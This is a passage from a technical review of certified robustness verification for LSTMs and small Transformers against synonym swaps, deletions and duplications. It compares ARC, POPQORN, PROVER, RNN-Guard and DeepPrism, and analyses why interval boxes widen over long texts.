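| LSTM | Deletions, duplications | 82.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 93% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Deletions, synonyms | 83.5% | 77.5% | 70.9% | 91% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Duplications, synonyms | 80.2% | 66.4% | 59.8% | 90% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Deletions, duplications | 82.6% | 71.8% | 66.2% | 92% |
| Tree-LSTM | Deletions, synonyms | 46.4% | 41.9% | 30.9% | 74% |
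| Tree-LSTM | Duplications, synonyms | 46.1% | 37.6% | 17.1% | 45% |
| Tree-LSTM | Deletions, duplications | 46.5% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 48% |

The 2021 paper gave the LSTM a certified accuracy of 55.4% for duplications and synonyms, which Zhang's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (2024), corrects to 58.7%. The original program had included some texts with three duplications when the limit was two. Its certificates were still valid, but the extra texts made certification fail too often.

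Duplications and synonyms together are the hardest combination, mostly because the networks themselves are less robust to it. The LSTM's exhaustive accuracy falls to 64.0%, while the share of robust inputs that ARC proves robust hardly changes. A likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that an attacker can duplicate the words that carry the sentiment but can delete only stop words.

For the Tree-LSTM, ARC fails to certify about half of the robust sentences in the two spaces with duplications. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is that the correct label has to outscore four other labels instead of one. Another is that they gave the bound much less weight in training. ARC training still made the Tree-LSTM much more robust, raising its exhaustive accuracy with duplications and synonyms from 17.9% to 37.6%.

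In the film-review space, which allows changes to stock phrases and punctuation as well as two synonym substitutions, the ARC-trained LSTM had an exhaustive accuracy of 77.1% and a certified accuracy of 74.2%. The normally trained LSTM had 71.0% and 21.0%, so ARC could still certify some predictions without certified training. Many sentences probably don't contain the stock phrases, which would leave only the two synonym substitutions to bound.

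Enumeration also showed that attack accuracy can rank networks wrongly. With duplications and synonyms, the HotFlip-trained bidirectional LSTM had an attack accuracy of 76.6%, against 71.4% for the ARC-trained one. When every text was tested, the HotFlip-trained network fell to 55.5% and the ARC-trained one to 66.4%. The HotFlip-trained network was no more robust than the ordinary one, which scored 56.1%, because it had learned to withstand the specific attack used to test it. ARC could certify it on only 0.1% of the sentences, so without enumeration its robust accuracy could have been anywhere between 0.1% and 76.6%.

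Huang and colleagues found a larger gap of this kind in 2019, using a character-level convolutional network and an attacker who could make three typing errors. After training against HotFlip, the network had an attack accuracy of 74.9% and an exhaustive accuracy of 25.8%. A network trained with interval bounds scored 73.1% on both.

### Larger perturbation spaces

Zhang and colleagues varied the limits on duplications and synonyms together from one to five to see how the bounds behave as the space grows. They used the LSTM trained for two of each, and could enumerate the space only up to three of each.

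| Uses of each transformation | Attack | Exhaustive | Certified | Exhaustive minus certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 67.3% | 63.7% | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% | 8.6 points |
| 3 | 68.9% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 12.4 points |
| 4 | 67.9% | unknown | 45.0% | at most 22.9 points |
| 5 | 67.6% | unknown | 41.7% | at most 25.9 points |

At five uses, the largest space of any test sentence has about $10^{10}$ texts, and ARC certifies 41.7% of the sentences. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics card. The sweep used the uncorrected program, so its figure of 55.4% at two uses is too low, and its other certified figures are probably somewhat too low as well.

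From one use to three, the network's true robust accuracy falls by 5.4 points and its certified accuracy by 14.2. Most of the drop in certified accuracy therefore comes from looser bounds. This is expected beyond two uses, because nothing in training kept the boxes narrow for texts with more changes. The true robust accuracy at five uses is unknown, but its decline was slowing, from 3.3 points between one and two uses to 2.1 between two and three. If that trend continued, it would be near 60% at five uses, and ARC would fail to certify about 30% of the robust sentences.

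The decline also depends on the transformation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with deletions in place of duplications, on the LSTM trained for that space. As the limit on deletions rose from one to two to three, certified accuracy fell from 75.2% to 72.5% to 72.2%, and exhaustive accuracy fell from 77.6% to 77.0% to 76.0%, leaving a gap of only 3.8 points. A short sentence contains few stop words, so raising the limit on deletions soon adds no new texts, whereas every word can be duplicated.

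### Long reviews and unlimited swaps

Short sentences are a favourable case because a box has only a few steps to widen. In the LSTMs and other gated networks that Xie and Alanwar trained, boxes saturated after a few dozen words. ARC's evidence on longer texts comes from IMDb, where Zhang and colleagues trained bidirectional LSTMs for one swap and for two. With so few swaps, enumeration is possible even for these longer texts. A review with thirty-three replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has only 34,057 variants with at most two swaps.

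Zhang and colleagues compared these networks with one trained by the method of Jia and colleagues, which they call CertSub, and with one trained by ASCC, which Dong, Luu and colleagues published in 2021. ASCC encloses the vectors of a word and its synonyms in their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them, and uses gradients to search that set for the worst point. The search may miss the worst point, so ASCC provides no proofs. They used ARC to compute the certified accuracies of all the networks.

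| Training | Clean | One swap: exhaustive | One swap: certified | Two swaps: exhaustive | Two swaps: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertSub, unlimited swaps | 76.8% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| ASCC, unlimited swaps | 82.8% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| ARC, one swap | 87.7% | 82.6% | 77.8% | | |
| ARC, two swaps | 86.3% | | | 78.2% | 71.0% |

ARC's networks do far better than CertSub's on every measure here. The one trained for two swaps correctly classifies 78.2% of reviews under every permitted pair of swaps, which is higher than the accuracy of CertSub's network on unaltered reviews. ARC also certifies most of the reviews that are actually robust, 94% with one swap and 91% with two. After certified training for so few swaps, the length of the reviews hurt certification much less than one might fear.

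The comparison favours ARC, however, because it uses the limits for which ARC's networks were trained. CertSub trains a network to withstand changes to every word at once. Its certified accuracy drops by only 2.2 points when the limit rises from one swap to two, and Jia and colleagues had certified 63.0% of reviews for their own LSTM with no limit on swaps. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for ARC's networks with ten swaps or unlimited swaps. If the attacker can change only two words, training for more sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily. Otherwise, CertSub may be the better choice.

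With two swaps, ASCC's network has the highest true robust accuracy in the table, 2.6 points above ARC's, but ARC can't certify it on a single review. Anyone choosing between the two networks by certified accuracy would pick the less robust one. ASCC might do even better with its default setup, which adjusts the word vectors during training, because Zhang and colleagues kept them fixed.

### Does a higher certified accuracy mean a more robust network?

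The convolutional network of Huang and colleagues is another example of how far certified results can be from the truth. The space allows three synonym swaps, which Huang and colleagues count as at most 5,136 variants of each SST2 sentence. Zhang and colleagues took the network's results from the earlier paper.

| Network | Clean | Attack | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Huang and colleagues | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 44.5% |
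| LSTM, ARC | 83.3% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 73.3% |

ARC's certified accuracy is 28.8 points higher than that of Huang and colleagues' method, but its network is only 1.4 points more robust, so nearly all of the difference lies in how much each method can prove. A plausible cause is that Huang and colleagues handle the limit on swaps more crudely.

ARC can be compared with A3T, the group's earlier system, only on exhaustive accuracy, because A3T gives no proof when the length of the text can change. ARC's LSTM beats A3T's convolutional network by 77.0% to 70.2% with deletions and synonyms, and by 64.0% to 57.7% with duplications and synonyms. Those A3T scores come from a version that uses HotFlip to find harmful examples during training. Zhang also reports 71.2% and 62.7% for a version that searches the space explicitly, which reduces the second lead to 1.3 points. Much of the remaining lead may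 come from the architecture, since even with ordinary training the LSTM was more robust than the convolutional network, by 4.5 points in the first space and 7.2 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two systems. They trained LSTMs with ARC's bounds for one of the two transformations, and for the other they enumerated the variants and trained on them. The table gives the results for duplications and synonyms, with Zhang's corrected certified accuracies.

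| Transformations bounded in training | Clean | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplications only | 82.6% | 66.7% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms only | 83.0% | 65.4% | 54.2% |
| Both (ARC) | 80.2% | 64.0% | 58.7% |

With duplications, ARC can certify more when training bounds more of the space, but the network is less robust. The differences in exhaustive accuracy are small and could be chance, since the papers don't give the spread across training runs. With deletions and synonyms, bounding both gave the highest certified and exhaustive accuracy. Still, with duplications, the restrictions that certified training puts on the weights may reduce robustness more than they improve it.

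### Replications and later uses

The code is public, but no one seems to have independently replicated these experiments. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describe ARC among the verifiers for recurrent networks but add no new measurements. Bouri and Saoud's IBP-trained LSTM had almost the same clean accuracy on IMDb as the CertSub baseline. This is some indirect evidence that the baseline was trained properly, so bad training is unlikely to explain ARC's lead.

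The main reuse of ARC is by the same group. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) applied it to a small Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. They rewrote the network's attention as a word-by-word calculation so ARC could carry boxes through it. On SST2 with two duplications and two synonyms, the Transformer trained for certification had 79.2% clean, 72.7% exhaustive and 64.8% certified accuracy. An ordinarily trained one had 79.9%, 63.3% and 9.1%, so the contrast between the two kinds of training appears here too.

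The Transformer's clean accuracy is lower than the LSTM's, but its exhaustive and certified accuracies are higher, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be more robust or easier to verify. It is more robust, even after ordinary training, where its exhaustive accuracy is 63.3% against the LSTM's 55.1%. Whether it is easier to verify depends on the training. After ordinary training, its certified accuracy is 9.1% against the LSTM's 0.6%. After certified training, ARC certifies 89% of the sentences on which the Transformer is robust. The LSTM's share is 92% with the corrected certified accuracy, or 87% with the original figure of 55.4%, which the Transformer paper used for its comparison. The Transformer had only one layer and two attention heads, and it omitted layer normalisation, a rescaling step that standard Transformers include.

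## Do tighter shapes than boxes certify more?

On an ordinarily trained LSTM, tighter shapes certify more than boxes because they track relationships between coordinates that a box ignores. On a network trained to have narrow boxes, there is much less room to improve on boxes, and boxes certified more in the one direct comparison. Tighter shapes also take far more computation. Most of the methods below were built to certify small changes to word vectors, image pixels or audio, so applying them to lists of synonyms takes an extra step.

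### Keeping the link between coordinates

In the two-word LSTM with the second word fixed at −0.5, the final cell value $c_2$ ranges from −0.019 to 0.142, while the box spans −0.054 to 0.178. The box is wider because it ignores the relation $h_1 = 0.731\tanh(c_1)$.

Linear relaxation keeps an approximate version of this equation. Draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve, at $c_1 = 0.288$ and $c_1 = 0.557$. In between, the curve lies above the line by at most 0.0044, so

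$$0.6129\,c_1 + 0.0283 \;\le\; h_1 \;\le\; 0.6129\,c_1 + 0.0328$$

The candidate $\tilde c_2 = \tanh(-0.5 - h_1)$ has similar bounds:

$$-0.5691\,h_1 - 0.4934 \;\le\; \tilde c_2 \;\le\; -0.5691\,h_1 - 0.4908$$

Substituting both into $c_2 = 0.731\,c_1 + 0.378\,\tilde c_2$ gives

$$0.5994\,c_1 - 0.1934 \;\le\; c_2 \;\le\; 0.5994\,c_1 - 0.1914$$

The slope is 0.5994 instead of 0.731 because it includes the offsetting effect of $h_1$. We insert the range of $c_1$ only at this point, which bounds $c_2$ between −0.021 and 0.142, almost exactly the true range.

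Two well-known verifiers for feed-forward networks, CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), work this way. DeepPoly stores an interval for each number in the network, plus one lower and one upper bound that are linear functions of earlier numbers. To bound an output, it uses backsubstitution, replacing each number with its linear bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain.

A zonotope keeps the same link in another form. It describes a set by a centre and some noise terms $\epsilon_i$, each of which varies between −1 and 1 and can move several coordinates at once. In the example,

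$$\begin{pmatrix} c_1 \\ h_1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4222 \\ 0.2893 \end{pmatrix} + \epsilon_1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.1346 \\ 0.0825 \end{pmatrix} + \epsilon_2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.0022 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first noise term moves $c_1$ and $h_1$ together, and the second covers the gap between the line and the curve. An affine map acts on the centre and on each noise vector separately, so it adds no error. Each nonlinear operation adds a new noise term for its own error. Carrying this zonotope through the second word also bounds $c_2$ between −0.021 and 0.142. Like a box, the zonotope moves through the text one word at a time.

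### Why LSTM gates need planes

Chords and tangents make it easy to find good bounding lines for a function of one variable, such as the hyperbolic tangent. An LSTM step also contains three products for each unit. The input gate times the candidate and the output gate times $\tanh(c_t)$ both have the form $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, and the forget gate times the old cell value has the form $\sigma(x)\,y$. Each product is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible inputs, so a linear bound on it is a plane that lies entirely above or below the surface.

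Neither surface is convex or concave. Take $g(x,y) = \sigma(x)\,y$, and let subscripts stand for partial derivatives. Since $g$ is linear in $y$, $g_{yy} = 0$, while the mixed derivative $g_{xy} = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$ is always positive. Hence

$$g_{xx}\,g_{yy} - g_{xy}^2 = -g_{xy}^2 < 0$$

so the surface is saddle-shaped everywhere. If a plane touches it at a point inside the rectangle, the surface rises above the plane in some directions and falls below it in others. A tangent plane is therefore never a valid bound there. Horizontal planes at the surface's highest and lowest points always work, but they are just the interval bounds again. The best tilted planes have no closed formula, so a verifier has to search for them.

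### Substituting backwards through time

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first published verifier of this kind for LSTMs. It finds each plane by gradient descent on a constrained optimisation problem. An LSTM with 32 units that reads seven inputs has $32 \cdot 7 \cdot 3 = 672$ products, and each needs an upper and a lower plane.

To find an upper bound on a class's score, POPQORN begins at the last step, where the score is a weighted sum of the hidden values. If a hidden value has a positive weight, its upper plane replaces it, and if the weight is negative, its lower plane does. The score's bound is then a linear function of the output gates' inputs and the cell values $c_m$. The gates' inputs are already linear in $x_m$ and $h_{m-1}$. Planes for the other two products replace $c_m$ with a linear function of $x_m$, $h_{m-1}$ and $c_{m-1}$. The same procedure then removes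 $h_{m-1}$ and $c_{m-1}$, and so on back to the first input, which leaves

$$\text{score} \;\le\; b + \sum_{t=1}^{m} a_t^\top x_t$$

The swap-counting recursion of Xu and colleagues starts from a bound of this form. POPQORN instead lets each input vector move by up to $\varepsilon$ from its original value $x_t^0$, measured in an $\ell_p$ norm. The largest value of the right-hand side is then

$$b + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \big( a_t^\top x_t^0 + \varepsilon\,\|a_t\|_q \big), \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

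The planes depend on the ranges of the gates' inputs, so POPQORN first has to bound those ranges by the same method, step by step from the start of the sequence. This adds to the computing time. On a server with 16 graphics cards, 1,000 certificates took about 4 hours for LSTMs that read four inputs and a day for those that read fourteen.

Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN mainly on MNIST handwritten digits, cutting each image into pieces that an LSTM read in order. For a 32-unit LSTM with four pieces, POPQORN proved robustness to changes of 0.020 per pixel on average, while an attack needed changes of 0.255. With fourteen pieces, the figures were 0.010 and 0.315. The largest safe change lies between the two figures, so the uncertainty about it grew from a factor of 13 to a factor of 32.

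Ko and colleagues also applied POPQORN to an LSTM that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and computed how far each word's vector could safely move while the others stayed fixed. The words whose vectors could safely move the least were often ones a reader would consider important, such as "mountain" in a question about a location.

### Choosing planes for the question at hand

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the gradient search with a faster method in a verifier called PROVER, which builds on DeepPoly. To find a lower plane for $f(x,y) = \sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, PROVER samples 100 points $(x_i, y_i)$ from the rectangle and solves

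$$\min_{A,B,C} \sum_i \big( f(x_i,y_i) - (A x_i + B y_i + C) \big) \quad \text{with } A x_i + B y_i + C \le f(x_i,y_i) \text{ for all } i$$

This linear program has only three unknowns, so it is quick to solve. But the plane may rise above the surface between the sampled points. PROVER therefore computes the exact minimum of $f$ minus the plane over the rectangle and adds it to $C$. If the plane is above the surface anywhere, this minimum is negative, and adding it lowers the plane just enough to make the bound sound.

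The minimum must be at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Writing $s = \sigma(x)$, the interior points satisfy

$$s^4 - (2+B)s^3 + (1+2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0$$

which has at most four solutions. For $\sigma(x)\,y$, the saddle shape rules out interior minima, so checking the edges is enough.

Even the plane closest to the surface may be the wrong one for a particular proof. Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM step that has two units, a zero initial cell vector and an input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2. All gates and the candidate receive $x$ in the first unit and $0.5x + 1$ in the second. The answer is correct if $h_2 > h_1$, so the verifier needs a positive lower bound on $h_2 - h_1$.

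The real difference is smallest at $x = 1.2$, where it is 0.10. Intervals give a lower bound of −0.30. The planes from the linear programs include

$$h_2 \ge 0.04\,v_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01, \qquad h_1 \le -0.09\,v_1 + 0.66\,c_1 + 0.14$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the inputs of the output gates. After backsubstitution, the lower bound is −0.11, so the proof still fails.

PROVER then computes five candidate planes for each bound. One comes from samples of the whole rectangle. The others come from samples of four overlapping triangles, each of which is the half of the rectangle on one side of a diagonal. The offset makes every candidate sound on the whole rectangle, and so any weighted average of the five is sound too. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the final lower bound on $h_2 - h_1$. In the example, the new plane for the second unit is

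$$h_2 \ge 0.10\,v_2 + 0.58\,c_2 - 0.11$$

and the lower bound on the difference rises to 0.01, which completes the proof.

The new plane is tighter than the first at one end of the input range and much looser at the other. At $x = 1.2$, where the difference is smallest, $h_2$ is really 0.537, and the bound rises from 0.427 to 0.495. At $x = -1.2$, $h_2$ is really 0.134, and the bound falls from 0.131 to 0.062. The proof still works with this looser bound because the real difference there is 0.18.

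Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on ten MNIST images, each cut into seven pieces. PROVER certified larger changes to every piece. For changes to the first piece, it took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with tuned ones, while POPQORN took 2,160. Tuning mattered most for LSTMs with several layers. On images cut into four pieces, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, it raised the certified share only from 89% to 91% for one layer but from 65% to 95% for three. (These shares are of images that the network classified correctly.)

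Ryou and colleagues also directly measured how much is lost by using intervals. Their spoken-digit classifier squares some values and takes logarithms before the LSTM runs. When they used intervals for those two operations and kept the planes everywhere else, the certified share fell from 86% to 61% at one noise level and from 70% to 20% at a higher one.

### Zonotopes, and changing every word at once

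Du and colleagues brought zonotopes to recurrent networks in 2021 with a verifier called Cert-RNN. It encloses the hyperbolic tangent between two parallel lines and each gate product between two parallel planes. The verifier uses the shared slope to scale the existing noise terms, then adds a new noise term whose size is half the distance between the lines or planes.

Parallel lines can extend beyond the range that a plain interval would give. In the two-word example, the zonotope lets $h_1$ reach 0.374, although the interval rule shows that it cannot exceed 0.370. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023, a different group from ARC's) therefore introduces InterZono, which combines the zonotope with a box and uses the tighter of the two ranges whenever the calculation requires one. The box would be looser on its own, but for a 32-unit LSTM on short film reviews, adding it raised certified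 accuracy from 6.8% to 14.8% in almost the same running time. For a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network of the same size, a simpler design than the LSTM, certified accuracy rose only from 17.4% to 17.8%.

*RNN-Guard* mainly examines the difference between perturbing one time step and perturbing all of them. A certificate for one step covers each word's changes only while the other words stay fixed. For a 20-word sentence with nine options per word, it covers 161 texts, compared with about $10^{19}$ when every word can change. In POPQORN's final formula, letting every word change means summing the terms $\varepsilon\|a_t\|_q$ over all words instead of using only the largest. It also widens the ranges inside the network, so the planes fit less closely.

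RNN-Guard's contribution is training for changes at every step. Zhang, Du and colleagues describe it as the first certified defence against such changes, but POPQORN's main MNIST experiment and several of PROVER's had already allowed every piece of an image to change. When every word vector could move by 0.03 per coordinate, the 32-unit LSTM trained with RNN-Guard reached 65.3% certified accuracy on film reviews. LSTMs trained with versions of POPQORN and Cert-RNN for a single changed step reached 1.0% and 0.7%.

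These results seem to conflict with a later table in the same paper, where a stronger attack lowers the RNN-Guard LSTM's accuracy to 56.8%, apparently at the same radius. That is below its certified accuracy, which shouldn't be possible if the certificates are correct. The attack may have moved the vectors further than the certificates allow, or the two measurements may have used different texts. If neither is true, some of the certificates must be wrong.

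Training with zonotopes is also slow. One epoch took 3,487 seconds, about 370 times as long as ordinary training, while interval training takes two to four times as long. These results all concern movements of word vectors, and Zhang, Du and colleagues leave word substitutions to future work. But a verifier could start from a box around each word's synonyms, as Jia and colleagues did in 2019.

### Flatter planes and more of them

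*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most recent improvement in single planes. The upper and lower planes enclose a solid over the rectangle of inputs, and its volume is the rectangle's area times the vertical distance between the planes at the centre. The paper's verifier, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of that distance and a measure of how far each plane's four corners lie above or below its centre.

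Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to solving for both planes together, whereas PROVER solves for each separately. But solving for them separately would give the same planes, because their objective is the sum of one part that depends only on the upper plane and one that depends only on the lower, and no constraint connects the two. The distance at the centre isn't really new either, because PROVER's objective approaches it as the number of samples grows. The main difference is the second quantity, which is zero for a horizontal plane and so favours flatter planes. These may help because backsubstitution multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so steep planes give more weight to uncertainty about earlier inputs.

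The table compares the certified shares for single planes. The digit networks have one layer of 32 units.

| Data | Allowed change per coordinate | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in four pieces | 0.012 | 45% | 83% |
| Digits in seven pieces | 0.012 | 14% | 53% |
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 77% | 84% |
| Film reviews | 0.07 | 48% | 59% |
| Film reviews | 0.09 | 27% | 28% |

The lead is large on digits and smaller on text. It nearly disappears when both verifiers use gradient descent to combine several planes. Lin and colleagues suggest that this tuning makes up for a worse starting point.

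The number of planes matters more. On a two-layer digit network with changes of 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% of images when it used four triangles per rectangle and 64% when it used sixteen smaller rectangles. The time rose from 22 to 38 seconds.

All of these planes have to be valid over the whole rectangle. Splitting removes that requirement by treating parts of the range as separate cases. If a gate's input lies between −2 and 2, for example, the verifier can run one proof for inputs from −2 to 0 and another for inputs from 0 to 2. The sigmoid is closer to a straight line on each half, so the bounds are tighter, and the original claim holds if both proofs succeed. But splitting ten inputs this way can require $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ proofs, so the verifier has to choose carefully which inputs to split.

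Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, add splitting of hidden units' ranges to POPQORN's bounds. When a proof fails, they use SHAP, an attribution method, to estimate how much each hidden unit at each time step contributes to the correct class's score. They keep the five highest-ranked units whose range includes zero and split the earliest first, since tightening an early range also tightens the later ones. For the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, they split at the point that leaves the least area between the bounding lines. They allow at most 31 splits.

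Most of their experiments use plain recurrent networks, but they also tested small LSTMs on 50 MNIST images. For each image, they widened the allowed change in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed, and then tried splitting at that size. The table shows the results for LSTMs with 32 units.

| Pieces per image | Images on which the plain bounds failed | Of these, certified after splitting |
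|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 4 | 50 | 18 |
| 7 | 50 | 8 |

Splitting helped in every configuration, but with images cut into seven pieces, it certified only 8 of 50. Lin and Hong explain that each additional step adds four relaxed gates, so a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error. The test checks only whether splitting certifies the first size at which the plain bounds fail, so the certified size may grow by as little as 0.001. The experiments include no text, and sentences usually have far more than seven words.

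### ARC against POPQORN

For word substitutions, Zhang and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of ARC's boxes with linear bounds, which they computed with POPQORN. They used the first 100 sentences of SST2 and allowed up to three synonym swaps. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence, and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes.

| Network | Certified by ARC | Certified by POPQORN | POPQORN crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
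| Ordinarily trained | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| ARC-trained | 67% | 22% | 45% |

POPQORN certifies more than five times as many sentences as ARC on the ordinary network, but only a third as many on the ARC-trained one. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but several differences between the two networks and between the two methods probably contribute.

First, the possible gain from a tighter method differs greatly between the two networks. For an ARC-trained LSTM, even a perfect verifier could have added only 4.6 points to ARC's certified accuracy on the whole SST2 test set with three swaps, because certified training had already removed most of the loss of precision that linear bounds are designed to avoid. POPQORN had much more to gain on the ordinary LSTM, where the gap was 64.3 points with two deletions and two swaps.

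POPQORN also had to certify a different set of inputs than ARC. It accepts only balls around a vector, so Zhang and colleagues gave it an $\ell_1$ ball, whose radius is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences between the original word's vector and that of its farthest synonym. Suppose a word has one synonym, which differs from it by 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates. The radius is then 10, so the ball contains vectors in which a single coordinate has moved by 10, whereas ARC's box allows each coordinate to move by only 0.1.

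Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two words' vectors. Under a linear bound with weights $a$, the box can change the score by at most the left-hand side of

$$\sum_j |a_j|\,|\delta_j| \;\le\; \max_j |a_j| \cdot \sum_j |\delta_j|$$

and the right-hand side is the largest change within the ball. With a single synonym, the ball is therefore never better than the box. With several synonyms, the box can extend beyond the ball in some directions, so the comparison can go either way.

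The ball probably hurts certification more on the ARC-trained network. ARC trains the network to be robust within the boxes around synonyms, but not to other movements of the same total size. The network may change its answer at some vectors inside the ball that belong to no synonym, and then no sound verifier could certify the ball, however tight its bounds. Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether POPQORN's run used the limit of three swaps or let every word move at once, which would enlarge the set further.

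The crashes make the size of the reversal uncertain. If POPQORN's 22% is a share of all 100 sentences, it certified 22 of the 55 on which it finished, or 40%. If it had also certified all 45 on which it crashed, it would have reached 67%, the same as ARC. The paper doesn't explain the crashes, but they could be related to certified training, which may push gates into ranges so narrow that the search for planes becomes numerically unstable.

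A fairer test would give both methods the same sets of word vectors and the same limit on swaps. ARC could in principle use tighter shapes, and Zhang and colleagues mention zonotopes as an option. The join is easy to compute for boxes, but two zonotopes generally have no unique smallest zonotope containing them. ARC would therefore need an approximate join after every word, and each join could lose some of the links that zonotopes are meant to keep.

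## Does the error stay small over long texts?

Whether boxes stay narrow over a long text depends on the network's weights. In an ordinarily trained LSTM, the excess width multiplies from word to word until the box contains nearly every state the network could have. Certified training appears to prevent this, since boxes can certify the resulting LSTMs on reviews hundreds of words long. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar published proofs and experiments that explain much of the difference.

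### Exactness in time

An LSTM computes each state from only the previous state and the current word, so a verifier can carry a box from word to word. This doesn't limit how much larger the box is than it needs to be, because each step starts from the whole previous box, including states that no text produces, and the next box has to contain whatever those states lead to.

To isolate this effect, suppose that a verifier could compute the best possible box at every step. Let $\mathrm{box}(S)$ be the smallest box around a set $S$, and let $R_t$ again be the set of states that real texts can reach after $t$ words. The verifier starts from $B_0 = \{0\}$ and computes

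$$B_t = \mathrm{box}\{\text{next states from any } s \in B_{t-1} \text{ under any permitted input}\}$$

Xie and Alanwar call boxes exact in time for a recurrence if

$$B_t = \mathrm{box}(R_t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

When this holds, the verifier can discard everything about the previous states except their box and still get the best box for the next states. The definition also works for other shapes, such as disks. It covers only the precision lost across steps, not the precision lost within a step when interval arithmetic returns a box larger than $B_t$. Both kinds of loss occurred in the two-word LSTM.

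### A recurrence that shrinks while its box grows

A recurrence with two coordinates and no gates can show the loss across steps on its own:

$$h_t = U h_{t-1} + b\,x_t, \qquad U = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each input $x_t$ is a number between $-e$ and $e$, and $h_0 = 0$. After one step, both coordinates equal $0.5x_1$, so the box has radius $0.5e$ in each. In the second step, the second coordinate becomes

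$$0.6\,(0.5x_1 - 0.5x_1) + 0.5x_2 = 0.5x_2$$

The first input cancels, and the true radius is still $0.5e$. But the box does not encode that the two coordinates were equal, so it allows one to be $0.5e$ while the other is $-0.5e$, and its radius becomes $0.6\,(0.5e + 0.5e) + 0.5e = 1.1e$.

The same thing happens at later steps. The matrix multiplies the length of every vector by $0.6\sqrt2 \approx 0.849$, so old inputs fade and the true states stay within about $4.7e$ of zero. For the box, we replace $U$ by its absolute values. A box of equal radii then grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, plus $0.5e$ for the new input, which adds up to

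$$2.5\,e\,(1.2^t - 1)$$

| Step | True radius, first coordinate | True radius, second coordinate | Radius of the interval box, both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50e$ | $0.50e$ | $0.50e$ |
| 2 | $1.10e$ | $0.50e$ | $1.10e$ |
| 5 | $1.72e$ | $1.55e$ | $3.72e$ |
| 10 | $2.51e$ | $2.10e$ | $12.98e$ |
| 20 | $2.92e$ | $2.58e$ | $93.34e$ |
| 50 | $3.03e$ | $2.68e$ | about $22{,}700e$ |

Each box is the smallest upright box around the image of the previous one, and all the loss comes from the rotation. $U$ shrinks the plane by a factor of 0.849 and rotates it by 45 degrees, and a square rotated by 45 degrees needs an upright box $\sqrt2$ times as wide. Since $0.849 \cdot \sqrt2 = 1.2$, the box grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step even though $U$ shrinks all distances. Moore described this wrapping effect in his 1966 book on interval analysis.

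A disk handles this recurrence much better because rotation doesn't change its shape or size. Its radius never exceeds $4.7e$. The disk isn't exact over time either, but Xie and Alanwar prove that, for fixed rotations like this one, its radius is at most $\pi/2$ times the distance from its centre to the farthest true state. A zonotope with a separate noise term for every input is exact here, but the number of terms grows with the text. If a verifier encloses some of them in a box to save memory, wrapping can return.

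When the matrices $T_t$ don't depend on the inputs, there is a general condition for exactness. An input that adds radius $u_s$ at step $s$ contributes the following radii at step $t$:

$$|T_t \cdots T_{s+1}|\,u_s \quad \text{(true)}, \qquad |T_t| \cdots |T_{s+1}|\,u_s \quad \text{(boxes)}$$

Boxes are exact in time if these two products agree for every $s$ and $t$. Mao and colleagues made the same comparison across the layers of a network instead of across time. The products always agree when the matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries, but $U$ is not diagonal and has negative entries.

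Some state-space models, which are recurrent networks that update their state by a linear rule, rotate the state in this way. Xie and Alanwar trained two of them on IMDb and bounded each with both boxes and disks, using the same weights and reviews. They measured looseness by dividing the drop in the correct class's lead that the bounds allow by an estimate of the largest drop that very small changes can actually cause. The median looseness on a review was above $10^{65}$ with boxes. With disks, it was between 5,000 and 6,200, and it stayed in that range when they put thousands of words of unrelated text before the review.

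### Recurrences that boxes can follow

Boxes are exact in time for Mamba, a well-known state-space model, and for minGRU, a simplified GRU from 2024, once the verifier has intervals for each step's coefficients. In both, every coordinate of the state, or channel, has its own recurrence

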